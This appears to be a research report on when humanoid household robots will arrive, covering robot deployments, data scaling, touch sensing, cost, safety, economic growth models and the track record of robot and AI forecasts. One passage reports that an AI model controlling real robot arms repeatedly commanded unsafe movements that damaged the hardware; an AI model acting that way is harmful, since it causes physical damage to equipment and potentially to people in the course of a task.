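| Robot | What it does | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1 | Mostly research and education | First sale |
| Tau's cleaning robots | Vacuum, wipe counters and take out trash in homes | Work under teleoperation |
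| Apollo 2 at Mercedes-Benz | Sorts metal brackets | Unsupervised work in a fixed workplace, in a trial only |
| Galbot's pharmacy robots | Regular service in automated pharmacies | Unsupervised work in a fixed workplace, if no operators steer them |
| Qiyuan Q1 | Companionship and entertainment | Awaiting first deliveries in September 2026 |
| Tesla Optimus | Tesla is preparing production | Before general sale |

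None of these robots has reached the fourth milestone, unsupervised work in an unfamiliar home. Tau comes closest to working in unfamiliar homes and Apollo 2 to working unsupervised, but a humanoid assistant must do both. Progress on one doesn't guarantee progress on the other. More operators could let Tau clean more homes without making it more independent, and Apollo 2 could become flawless at sorting brackets without being able to load a dishwasher.

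Mass ownership is even further away. At the third quarter's pace, makers would need more than 15 years to ship a million humanoids, although that pace has been rising fast.

Tesla's plans would change those numbers. It is converting part of its car plant in Fremont, California, to build Optimus, and HumanoidMegaHub reported in December 2026 that shipments would begin in 2027, after Musk's earlier dates had slipped. Also in Fremont, the American maker Agility Robotics opened a 60,000-square-foot training school for robots in July. The farm-equipment maker AGCO has signed a commercial contract for Agility's humanoid, Digit, which is due to start work at an AGCO factory in Kansas in 2027.

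## Would faster AI research bring capable robots sooner?

Tau's operators can do some chores with a robot that current AI can't fully control. A better AI model might let the same robot do them without an operator, and faster AI research might produce that model sooner. Whether it would depends on how well general AI progress carries over to physical skill and how much of the remaining work is AI research.

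### How AI progress could reach robots

General AI models already do the planning for some robots. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) expect language models to play a larger part in deciding what needs doing, where objects belong and how far a job has got. The robot maker Figure uses OpenAI's models for this, and Musk has said that his own company's model, Grok, will coordinate Optimus. A robot built this way can plan better as soon as its language model improves, without any new robot data.

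General models can also control a robot's arms directly. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on six tasks with a two-armed robot, such as stacking bowls and putting the cap on a pen. At each step, the model received camera images and chose each gripper's position, angle and opening, for up to 40 actions. The best models scored 45–48%, with credit for partial progress. They seldom completed a whole task, although five of the nine models stacked the bowls in at least 70% of attempts.

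Leet and colleagues also describe a test by Zhang and colleagues, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat all 40 published robot-control entries on a set of 42 simulated tasks. On real robot arms, Astra repeatedly commanded unsafe movements that damaged the hardware, and the researchers stopped after 33 trials.

AI's coding ability could also bring capable robots sooner. A language model can write and train a separate program to control a robot's individual movements. In simulated tests by Berman and colleagues, this was more reliable than having the language model choose each movement itself. Faster coding could shorten the preparation for physical experiments as well. In one experiment with 22 robots, reported in *Models Matter* (2026), designing the software and network communication took 600 hours, while the learning trials took about 80.

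Roboticists have also adopted the method behind language models: training one large model on broad data, then refining it for each task. The Toyota Research Institute compared such a model with models trained on single tasks, across 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated attempts. According to Rivière and Denain, the general model matched or beat the single-task models on nearly all tasks. Better ways to train large models could therefore improve robots too, if there is enough data to train on.

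### What more data buys

In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured how much training on video of people helps a robot. The 20,854 hours of video came mostly from head-mounted cameras worn in homes, shops and other workplaces. Software estimated the positions of the wrists and fingers and translated them into joint angles for a robot hand with 22 joints. A vision-language-action model learned to predict these movements, then learned each test task from at most 100 teleoperated demonstrations. The five tasks included separating one card from a deck, unscrewing a bottle cap and moving liquid with a syringe.

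With 1,000 hours of video, the robot's average task-completion score was 0.30 out of 1. With 20,000 hours it was 0.71, with no sign of levelling off. The model's error in predicting hand movements in unseen video followed a simple curve:

error = constant − 0.003 × ln(hours of video)

Each doubling of the video lowers the error by about 0.002, which is 0.003 × ln 2. A company that doubled its video every year would therefore reduce the error by only that same amount each year. The curve can't continue forever, because the error can't fall below zero.

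More robot data also brings diminishing gains. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) reports an average score of 0.47 after training on 100,000 robot demonstrations and 0.58 after a million, which closed only about a fifth of the gap to a perfect score. In *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (2026), as robot data increased from 200 to 3,000 hours, success in unfamiliar settings rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data.

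AI research can make the same data more useful. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, reports that the company Generalist AI trained models on more than 270,000 hours of real manipulation. Models with about a billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) stopped improving as data grew, while those with seven billion or more kept improving. But Generalist AI measured prediction error, and the survey finds no reliable link yet between that error and success on a real robot. Zheng and colleagues did find a close link, though only on their own five tasks.

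### Brooks's argument about touch

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies have built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and thousands of factory robots, thinks video leaves out essential information. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles with the matches and takes four times as long, although she can still see them and feel the forces in her muscles. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, including about 1,000 in each fingertip.

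Companies hope that enough data will do for dexterity what it did for speech, images and language. Brooks replies that those successes relied on earlier work to capture the right information. Telephone engineers had already worked out which parts of a sound listeners need, and writing had already turned language into symbols. People have no comparable way to record, store and play back touch. A video shows where the fingers went but not how hard they pressed. In September 2025, Brooks concluded that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away.

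EgoScale directly challenges this argument, since its robot relied on cameras and the positions of its own joints. In a further test, the robot unscrewed water bottles 55% of the time after one robot demonstration and 100 human demonstrations for each bottle. This is well short of human dexterity, but more than Brooks's argument would lead one to expect from video.

A better general model can also make up for some of the touch sensing that a robot hand lacks. In the bowl-stacking task, the gripper gave the same reading whether it had pinched the thin wall of a bowl or closed on nothing. Leet and colleagues found that the stronger models tested their grip by trying to lift the bowl, while weaker ones often wasted actions trying to grasp a bowl they already held. But lifting an object to check the grip takes time and would be risky with a full glass.

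*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) points out that people can farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Operators have also handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. These examples show that crude hands can do skilled work under good control, but not that they can do everything. When a reader mentioned a woman who was born without a sense of touch and lives independently, Brooks answered that nobody without touch could reach into a bag pocket, recognise the objects inside and pull out the right one.

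Touch sensing may improve as well. Brooks describes a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that attaches a robot hand to a glove, parallel to the wearer's own hand. The wearer moves the robot's fingers and feels forces at the joints, while sensors on the robot hand record what it touches. This provides some of the data that video lacks, but a person still has to perform every demonstration. Brooks told another reader that he was arguing only against the plan to learn dexterity from ordinary cameras, which he attributed to Tesla and Figure, and not against alternative sensors.

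### Data, wear and cost

Robot demonstrations are expensive to record, and training repeatedly on the same ones is a poor substitute for new data. *Mind to Hand* (2025) found that a model learns less from each repetition.

Human video is a partial solution, because people can record it while doing work they would do anyway. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) kept robot data fixed while increasing human video from zero to 7,831 hours, and the robot's success rate on four tasks rose with each increase. But in *UniWAM* (2026), human video helped only in larger datasets, because at small scale the differences between people and robots interfered with learning.

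Learning by trial and error on real robots is slow. In the longest experiment in *Models Matter*, 22 robots took 68 days to make 693,000 attempts, about one attempt per robot every three minutes. A shorter, three-day experiment needed about 50 hours of safety work and upkeep. AI could write the software for such an experiment much faster, but the robots would still need time to move.

Robot hands also wear out. Brooks says nobody has built jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for real industrial use. AI might suggest a better finger within an hour, but engineers would still have to build it and run it for a long time to find out how it fails.

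Robots are also unlikely to get cheaper as quickly as computers did. In *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots*, Brooks explains that engineers could reduce the current in a circuit by a factor of about four million because it only had to distinguish a 1 from a 0. A robot that lifts a laundry basket has to support the same weight however it is designed. Brooks thinks the price of robots might fall by a factor of four at most.

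Brooks may be right about the price, but a capable robot wouldn't have to be much cheaper than today's to be worth buying. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced labour costing $30 an hour. This assumes the robot works as fast as a person. On four industrial assembly tasks in *Models Matter*, robots took three to four times as long as people, which would extend the payback period to between four and six months. Many factories would accept that, provided the robot could do the work and its hands lasted.

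### Falling and certification

Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size walking robot. Such robots use powerful motors to correct a stumble, and if the correction fails, a metal leg can swing hard into anything nearby. Small robots are a poor guide to this danger, because a robot with twice the height, width and depth weighs eight times as much and, by Brooks's estimate, needs at least eight times the energy to balance. He doesn't expect humanoids to be certified to work in the same space as people until someone designs a much safer walking robot.

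Wheels are the simplest solution, and Brooks expects future "humanoids" to use them. A wheeled robot is less likely to fall, but it can't climb ordinary stairs, and its arms can still hurt someone.

A commenter from Agility Robotics, Digit's maker, told Brooks that work was under way to extend industrial safety standards to humanoids. Until then, factories can keep the robots physically apart from workers, which isn't practical in a home kitchen. The commenter called 24 months a conservative timeline for a robot that could safely work outside an enclosure in industrial settings. Brooks, who had once stood too close to a Digit when it fell, advised against expecting it that soon.

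Faster AI research could help robots fall less often, since developers can train balance software in simulation. Regulators would probably still want evidence from real machines. Measuring how often rare accidents happen takes many hours of operation, which faster research can't shorten.

### Do physical skills improve as fast as software skills?

If general AI progress carried over fully to robots, physical skills should improve about as fast as software skills. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared progress in several fields, using published scores and estimates of how long the tasks take people. Time horizons for software, mathematics contests and science questions ranged from 50 to over 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer through its screen or a web page were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates.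 Tesla's self-driving system improved much more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months.

Over five years, a horizon that doubles every four months grows about 33,000-fold, while one that doubles every 20 months grows eightfold.

METR counted an hour of driving without the driver taking over as success at an hour-long task. If the system averages ten hours between interventions and is equally likely to fail at any moment, it has a 50% chance of lasting 10 × ln 2, or about seven hours. The data came from a website that collects Tesla owners' reports and records from tracking apps. Drivers may use the system only where they expect it to work, and METR thought Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla. The 20-month figure is therefore weak evidence about driving in general and even weaker evidence about robot hands.

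METR's appendix also lists RLBench, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, but METR drew no conclusion about robots from it. METR named more detailed RLBench data among the first things it wanted for future work. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has since repeated the general conclusion that other fields show similar exponential trends at very different levels.

Leet and colleagues measured progress on real robot arms. The best score on their six tasks doubled every 53.9 days (95% confidence interval: 36 to 60 days) between July and October 2026. The highest number of steps completed per hour rose by a factor of 4.4, and the lowest cost per step fell by a factor of 6.2.

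This is faster than the recent doubling of software time horizons, but the two rates aren't comparable. A score of 48% can double only once, whereas a time horizon has no upper limit. The period was also only four months. Because of the 40-action limit, a model could raise its score by wasting fewer movements, without learning anything new. On the hardest task, standing two bottles upright, the models got one upright in only 6 of 180 attempts and never both. The experiment is good evidence that progress in general models improves control of robot arms, but it's weak evidence of how long this pace will last.

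Some physical tasks also need quick decisions. *Action Windows Are Inherently Temporal* (2026) tests tasks in which the chance to act soon passes, such as catching a falling ruler. Human operators scored 85.4% at normal speed, while automated methods struggled to finish, partly because deciding what to do used up the available time. Longer reasoning, which has greatly helped language models, would make this problem worse.

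### Illustration: the last 1% of reliability

Suppose a household chore has 50 steps and a mistake at any step spoils it. A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the chore 61% of the time (0.99^50). At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 95% of the time. The effort needed to cut the error rate tenfold like this depends heavily on the task.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, measured this cost in simulation. They trained a robot arm to put a peg into a hole and found that the failure rate fell as a power of the number of demonstrations, *N*:

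failure rate ∝ *N*^*a*

With 10 mm of clearance around the peg, *a* was −0.72, so a tenfold reduction in failures would take about 25 times as many demonstrations. With 4 mm, *a* was −0.19, and the same reduction would take about 180,000 times as many. That last figure is extrapolated far beyond the data, but it shows why collecting more demonstrations is sometimes not a practical way to reduce failures.

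Better equipment and clearer demonstrations can help where more data can't. Xu and colleagues fitted a second curve to estimate the smallest clearance the system could ever manage. A camera on the robot's wrist reduced this limit from 3.85 to 2.35 mm, and demonstrations without hesitant corrections reduced it further, to 1.27 mm.

A robot with 99% reliability per step would also do as well as one with 99.9% if it detected and corrected nine out of ten mistakes. Leet and colleagues found that general models could usually work out how to recover from a failed action, and that the stronger models' low scores mostly followed mistakes they couldn't undo, such as knocking an object off the table.

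### Illustration: ten years become 6.4

Suppose a capable robot needs four years of model research, then three years of data collection, then three years of hardware and safety work. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, it takes about five months, and the total falls from ten years to 6.4. Even if the research took no time, the other work would still take six years. The table adds two variations.

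| | Model research | Data collection | Hardware and safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's pace | 4 years | 3 years | 3 years | 10 years |
| Research 10× faster | 0.4 | 3 | 3 | 6.4 years |
| Research 10× faster, data collection 2× faster | 0.4 | 1.5 | 3 | 4.9 years |
| Research 10× faster, then data and hardware work side by side | 0.4 | 3 | 3 | 3.4 years |

In practice, companies already collect data and build hardware while research continues. If all three could run side by side from the start, the robot would take four years at today's pace and three with the faster research. Robots would arrive sooner than if the work were done in sequence, but faster AI research would account for little of the time saved.

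The durations are invented, and real ones could be much longer. Brooks first rode in a Waymo self-driving car on a California freeway in 2012, and 13 years later the service covered limited areas of a few American cities. Better AI might have shortened that delay, since some of the time was spent making the software safe enough.

### Robots that build robots

Faster AI research could also increase the number of robots indirectly, if robots built more robots, chips and factories. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, estimates how quickly an economy could grow if machines did all the work. He starts with US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, adds the robots and computing needed to replace the workers, then looks for the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together.

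In simplified form, an economy's output *x* has to cover the materials it uses up (*Ax*), the replacement of worn-out equipment (*δKx*) and new equipment for growth (*gKx*):

*x* = *Ax* + (*δ* + *g*)*Kx*

The highest possible *g* is called the von Neumann growth rate. The table gives results from Binder's article and from his longer calculation, *The AI industrial explosion*. The results assume today's production methods and no new technology.

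| Assumption | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| All output reinvested | about 1 year |
| Delays in construction included | well under 2 years |
| Only half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| No fossil fuels, at today's costs | closer to 2 years than 1 |
| Robots and computing 10× as expensive, equipment used as much as today | just over 2 years |

Binder's main result agrees with several earlier estimates, including one that Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar published at Forethought in 2025. Binder's result describes an economy that already consists mostly of heavy industry and robots, a state today's economy would need several years to reach. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double and then two more to double again, while robot production grows from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

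Chips could slow this down. Readers of the longer calculation objected that the most advanced chips depend on a complex industry with long lead times. Binder replied that chip-making needs only a small share of the economy's equipment, but said he had not studied this bottleneck in detail.

The calculation also assumes machines that can already do human work, so it gives no reason to expect them soon. Binder argues separately that an AI system able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, and that hardware is not the obstacle, which Brooks disputes. The introduction to Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), makes the related objection that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives little indication of how likely it is. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 economic indicators of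 such growth and finds "no decisive evidence of takeoff at present".

If the explosion began, it would matter most for mass ownership. If production started at the third quarter's rate of about 64,000 humanoids a year and doubled every year, it would take more than seven years to reach ten million a year. Binder's tens of millions within a few years would therefore require a much faster start. Binder expects investors to make that possible by outbidding everyone else for machinery, which would at first make physical goods more expensive. Families that wanted robots for housework would also have to compete with factories that wanted them to build more robots.

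## How accurate were past forecasts about robots and AI?

The dates in many famous forecasts about robots and AI were far too early. Since 2022, however, AI has passed several tests well before skilled forecasters expected. Both kinds of error are relevant to humanoid assistants, which need clever software and a capable body.

### Simon, Good and Minsky

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning champion, 40 years later, in 1997.

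Simon's best-known forecast was that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, traces it to 1960, though writers often date it to 1965, when a book repeated it. By either date, the deadline passed in the 1980s without any machine coming close.

Simon's sentence sounds less sweeping in context. He went on to say that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs that need flexible handling of rough surroundings, and in face-to-face service. Housework is largely this kind of work. Simon was badly wrong about what machines could do by 1980, but he has so far been right about some of the jobs that would be hardest to automate.

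Between 1962 and 1970, I. J. Good, who proposed the intelligence explosion, postponed his predicted date by 16 years. In 1962 he guessed that the explosion would come in 1978, and in 1970 he guessed that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive around 1994, give or take ten years.

Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. A more famous but less accurate forecast appeared in 1970, when Life magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser gives good reasons to distrust the article. It called Alan Turing "Ronald" and said the robot Shakey could explore the Moon for months, although Shakey could barely get down a straight corridor.

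### Household robots and earlier humanoids

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", reportedly said in 1978 that domestic robots were "anywhere from five to 500 years away". The forecast is still correct, but its range is too wide to be useful for planning.

Companies have been more hopeful about humanoids. Rodney Brooks, who began building them in 1992, has a slide from a 1998 talk with much the same sales pitch that humanoid companies use today. Honda unveiled its walking humanoid ASIMO in 2000 and retired it in 2022 without selling it to households. SoftBank began selling Pepper, a talking humanoid on wheels, in 2015 and stopped making it in 2020.

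These withdrawals show that an impressive humanoid can fail to become a useful product. They are weaker evidence about today's robots, because ASIMO and Pepper had no AI models comparable to those that now control robot arms.

Some earlier humanoids did useful work. Brooks's company Rethink Robotics delivered thousands of Baxter and Sawyer robots, which had arms but no legs, between 2012 and 2018. One Sawyer worked in an Oregon factory until late 2025 and had run for 35,236 hours. But Rethink closed in 2018, and success in factories didn't lead to a robot that could work in a home.

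### Musk's dates for cars and for Optimus

Elon Musk's forecasts are easier to check than most because many of them include a year. In an interview published as *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years* (Korosec, 2015), he said, "I think we will have complete autonomy in approximately two years." He went on to give later dates for both cars and robots.

| When Musk said it | Forecast | What happened |
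|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | Over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | None in 2020; about ten cars, with safety monitors, in June 2025 |
| July 2020 | Basic functions for driving anywhere without a person, in 2020 | Not achieved |
| January 2021 | Self-driving more reliable than a human driver in 2021 | Not achieved |
| July 2025 | Driverless rides for about half the US population by the end of 2025, if regulators agreed | Not achieved |
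| August 2021 | An Optimus prototype in 2022 | Shown in September 2022 |
| April 2022 | Optimus ready for production in 2023, Musk hoped | Not achieved |
| June 2024 | Limited production in 2025, with over 1,000 robots working at Tesla | A few hundred shipped at most |
| April 2026 | Production starting in late July or August 2026 | In December, shipments were expected in 2027 |

The forecast that came true was for a prototype that didn't have to do useful work. Musk also correctly predicted the day in October 2020 when Tesla would release a test version of its self-driving software, but that version still needed an attentive driver. A company has much more control over when it demonstrates a machine than over when the machine becomes reliable enough to run unsupervised.

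Hudson Labs (2026), a financial research company, scored Musk's public predictions about Tesla. Of the 43 it could score from February 2019 to the end of 2021, eight came true on time. The other 35 include all ten forecasts of unsupervised driving or a robotaxi service.

That tally makes the record look somewhat worse than it was. Hudson Labs counts Musk's forecast of more than 500,000 deliveries in 2020 as a miss because Tesla delivered 499,550 cars. Three more misses are successive dates for the same presentation about batteries. Musk also forecast that deliveries would grow by more than 50% in 2021, and they grew by 87%. The self-driving forecasts are a more serious failure because they were wrong by years and Musk kept repeating them.

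Other executives' forecasts were no more accurate. Brooks keeps a list of 20 predictions about self-driving cars that major executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and Brooks judged that none had come true.

### Ninety-five predictions and a spreadsheet error

Well-known failures are not a fair sample of all forecasts, so researchers have tried to collect forecasts systematically. Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for roughly human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range.

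Forecasters' dates for human-level AI often differed by 50 years. Forecasters favoured dates 16 to 25 years in the future, which made up 21 of the 62 predictions labelled as coming from experts (34%) and 13 of the 33 others (39%). A forecaster who names such a date can claim to be working on something important with little risk of being proved wrong before retirement.

Armstrong and Sotala found little support for the popular theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

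Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted conclusion was that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts' predictions and past failed predictions. The comparison with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data did not record who was an expert. The analysis had used a column for how each forecaster arrived at a date, where one possible entry was "expert authority". An AI researcher who gave reasons for a date could therefore count as a non-expert. Good, Brooks and three others were in both groups.

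Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and blamed a misunderstanding about what the data meant. Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the forecasters' actual fields:

| Group | Predicted human-level AI in 10–25 years | In more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
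| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, though some contain very few people. People who worked on general AI were the most likely to say "about 20 years". They may have known more about the subject, or they may have chosen the work because they were already optimistic. The table isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Turning a remark into a date also takes some guesswork. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version of the same collection, notes that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably mean similar things, but taking midpoints would put them 50 years apart. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results and other unsuitable entries, added some missing predictions, and ended up with 65.

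People who make public predictions also tend to give earlier dates than people who answer surveys. AI Impacts compared similar groups and found a difference of roughly a decade, although about half of the surveys showed no clear gap. People who expect AI soon may be more likely to volunteer a prediction, because it makes a more exciting story than AI arriving in 80 years.

The same bias affects what people remember about the early years of AI. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27% expected machines to reach adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 42% expected it to take more than 50. The 42% were predicting human-level AI after 2022, a forecast that has held up far better than Simon's but that people rarely quote. Muehlhauser adds that most early AI publications gave no date.

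Even a fair sample of forecasts would be hard to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that old forecasts were often too vague to judge and rarely stated how confident the forecaster was. They also usually couldn't be compared with a simple baseline, such as assuming that a trend would continue, so nobody could tell whether the correct ones took any skill.

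### Brooks's predictions of 2018

Brooks avoided some of these problems by making dated predictions on 1 January 2018 about self-driving cars, robots and AI, and human spaceflight, and promising to score them every year until 2050. In the eighth update, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that the predictions held up well but were "a little too optimistic" overall, although many readers in 2018 had found them very pessimistic.

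Brooks's predictions about robots are among those that now look early. He predicted that no laboratory would demonstrate a robot carrying a package from a van to inside a front door before 2025. By January 2026 nobody had shown anything like it, and Brooks no longer expected such robots to be in use this decade. He had also predicted that no robot able to get around almost any American home, with its clutter and steps, would be demonstrated before 2026, and nobody had demonstrated one yet. Suction grippers had become much better at picking objects from jumbled piles, but progress on hands with fingers had been very slow.

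A prediction of "no earlier than 2025" is fairly safe, because it would be correct if the robot arrived in 2026, in 2060 or never. If the date passes with nothing in sight, Brooks often counts the prediction as too optimistic, which is honest, but a strict scorer would count it as correct. The record is therefore good evidence that Brooks was right to doubt others' early dates, but poor evidence that he can predict when something will arrive.

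Brooks also scores one AI prediction generously. In 2018 Brooks predicted that the next big thing in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, from ideas already published. Large language models became the next big thing in 2023, and the key paper had appeared in 2017. These models are a form of deep learning, though, as Brooks's own description of them makes clear, so the prediction was right about the timing but wrong that the breakthrough would come from a different approach.

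Two of the misses were in the physical world. Brooks had predicted that a driverless taxi service able to pick people up and drop them off anywhere in part of a major city would not exist before 2032. Waymo offered something that looks and feels like this in San Francisco eight years sooner, though Brooks objects that people still help the cars remotely. Brooks also admits he missed the growth in flights of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which flew 46 times in its first eight years and had reached a total of 582 flights eight years later.

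### Forecasts that were too slow

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for a forecasting tournament about threats to humanity. Some were experts in fields such as AI and climate, and others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had been settled.

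Both groups underestimated AI progress. One question was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Three others were about scores on benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension).

| Outcome | Probability given by superforecasters | Probability given by experts |
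|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The four questions were far from independent, since better language models raised all the scores together. The forecasters therefore made something closer to one large mistake than four, but it was about the main development in AI during those years. If the questions had been independent, the chance of all four turning out this way would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 by the experts'.

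By contrast, the same people overestimated progress in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

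The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Their better result on AI may therefore reflect general optimism as well as knowledge. Neither group was clearly more accurate across all the short-term questions.

Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than two simple rules, which assume either that nothing changes or that the current trend continues. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate, but still no better than extending the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute says this was partly because many questions concerned slow-moving trends or unlikely events that never happened.

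Specialists have recently underestimated AI's effect on AI research too. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR then estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Taken at face value, that increase in speed was three to seven times as large as Greenblatt had expected. By METR's estimate, progress was also several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 that many readers had considered extreme.

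It is too early to score this forecast as a clear miss, because the pace of AI research, unlike an olympiad result, is still only an estimate. METR's estimate is uncertain enough that the true figure could be near 1.3, the top of Greenblatt's range.

### Do digital skills come early and physical products late?

These cases suggest that AI acquires digital skills sooner than forecast, while physical products arrive later. To test this rule, the table also includes cases that don't fit it.

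| | Sooner than forecast | Later than forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Digital skills | Olympiad gold; scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY | World chess champion; the early forecasts of human-level AI; time saved by AI coding tools in early 2025 |
| Physical products and services | Waymo's taxis, by Brooks's date; Falcon 9 launches; Tesla's deliveries in 2021 | Musk's self-driving cars; production of Optimus; cheap green hydrogen; carbon capture |

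The rule holds more often than not for recent forecasts, but it would have failed in 1980, when Simon's and Good's digital forecasts looked badly wrong. Digital skills began to arrive earlier than forecast only once researchers had a method that kept improving as they added data and computing power. If a similar method emerges for robots, forecasts based on past slow progress could also turn out too late.

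Even recent digital forecasts can be too optimistic. In METR's 2025 trial, experts predicted that AI would save experienced developers a lot of time on real work, but it slowed them down. The tournament's participants, who underestimated how fast AI would improve, were forecasting test scores. Part of the apparent difference between digital and physical forecasts may therefore be a difference between passing a test and doing a job.

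It also matters who made the forecasts. The dates for self-driving cars and Optimus came from executives with something to sell, while the forecasts that AI beat came mainly from people with no product to promote. Comparing Musk on robotaxis with superforecasters on mathematics therefore can't separate the effect of the subject from the effect of who made the forecast. The tournament avoids this problem because the same people forecast both AI and climate technology, and they erred in opposite directions. That makes it the best evidence for the rule, but it includes only four results on AI and two on climate technology, and none involved a robot.

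Driverless taxis are the closest precedent for humanoid assistants, since they too combine AI with a machine that can injure people. They arrived years later than the executives had predicted, but years earlier than Brooks had. By one estimate, Waymo had over 1,800 cars in five American cities in August 2025.

Whether driverless cars have arrived also depends on what counts as driverless. Brooks points out that the term once meant a car that needed no outside help. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but some stopped and sent requests for a person to confirm that it was safe. The requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked junctions. A passenger may not care about this help, but the company has to pay for it. People could similarly declare a forecast of household robots correct even though remote workers handle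 the difficult moments.

Sceptics can also be wrong about the near future. In January 2026, Brooks wrote that Tesla was not on a path to a real taxi service, and that its planned car without a steering wheel was years from realistic deployment. That car began carrying paying passengers in Austin in September. By November, Tesla was running taxis without a safety supervisor in eight cities in Texas and Florida. This is still far less than Musk had promised for 2020, and it arrived roughly nine years after the date he gave in 2015.

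Averaging the two forecasts would have worked well in this case. Musk's 2015 forecast was for 2017, and Brooks's was for 2032 at the earliest. The midpoint is 2024, when Brooks says Waymo's San Francisco service came to look and feel like the one predicted. But one success could easily be luck, and Musk and Brooks were not forecasting exactly the same thing.

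## When do forecasters expect humanoid assistants, and how do they reason?

Forecasters' dates for humanoid assistants range from 2026 to the 2040s, but the dates often refer to different milestones. For example, a humanoid could go on sale in 2027, learn to clean most homes by 2032 and be unable to change a baby's diaper until 2041, so three forecasters who each gave one of those dates could all be right.

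### The open forecasts

Prediction platforms have the most exact definitions, because their users need to know what would settle a question. One of the strictest is in *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*, a question on Manifold, where people bet play money. For the answer to be yes, somebody must build a robot before 2030 that works on its own in a variety of homes and does at least five of six kinds of chore: cleaning, laundry, dishes, cooking, plant care and pet care. The robot can take up to five times as long as a person, but it can't fail at more than 5% of its chores, and independent reviews or case studies must document its work in real homes.

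To keep its failure rate to 5% on a chore with 50 steps, a robot needs to be about 99.9% reliable at each step, unless it can correct its own mistakes. The criteria set no maximum price, so a robot that costs a million dollars could count.

Users of Metaculus, a similar platform, compete to be accurate rather than to win play money. Metaculus' *When will a general purpose robotic manipulator be available* (2022) also gives 53 users' forecast for a "reliable and general household robot". Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot* covers an easier milestone, a robot that costs under $20,000 and can learn new tasks from video. The diaper forecast comes from Metaculus (2024), and Metaculus (2024) gives a date for the sale of Tesla's robots to American consumers.

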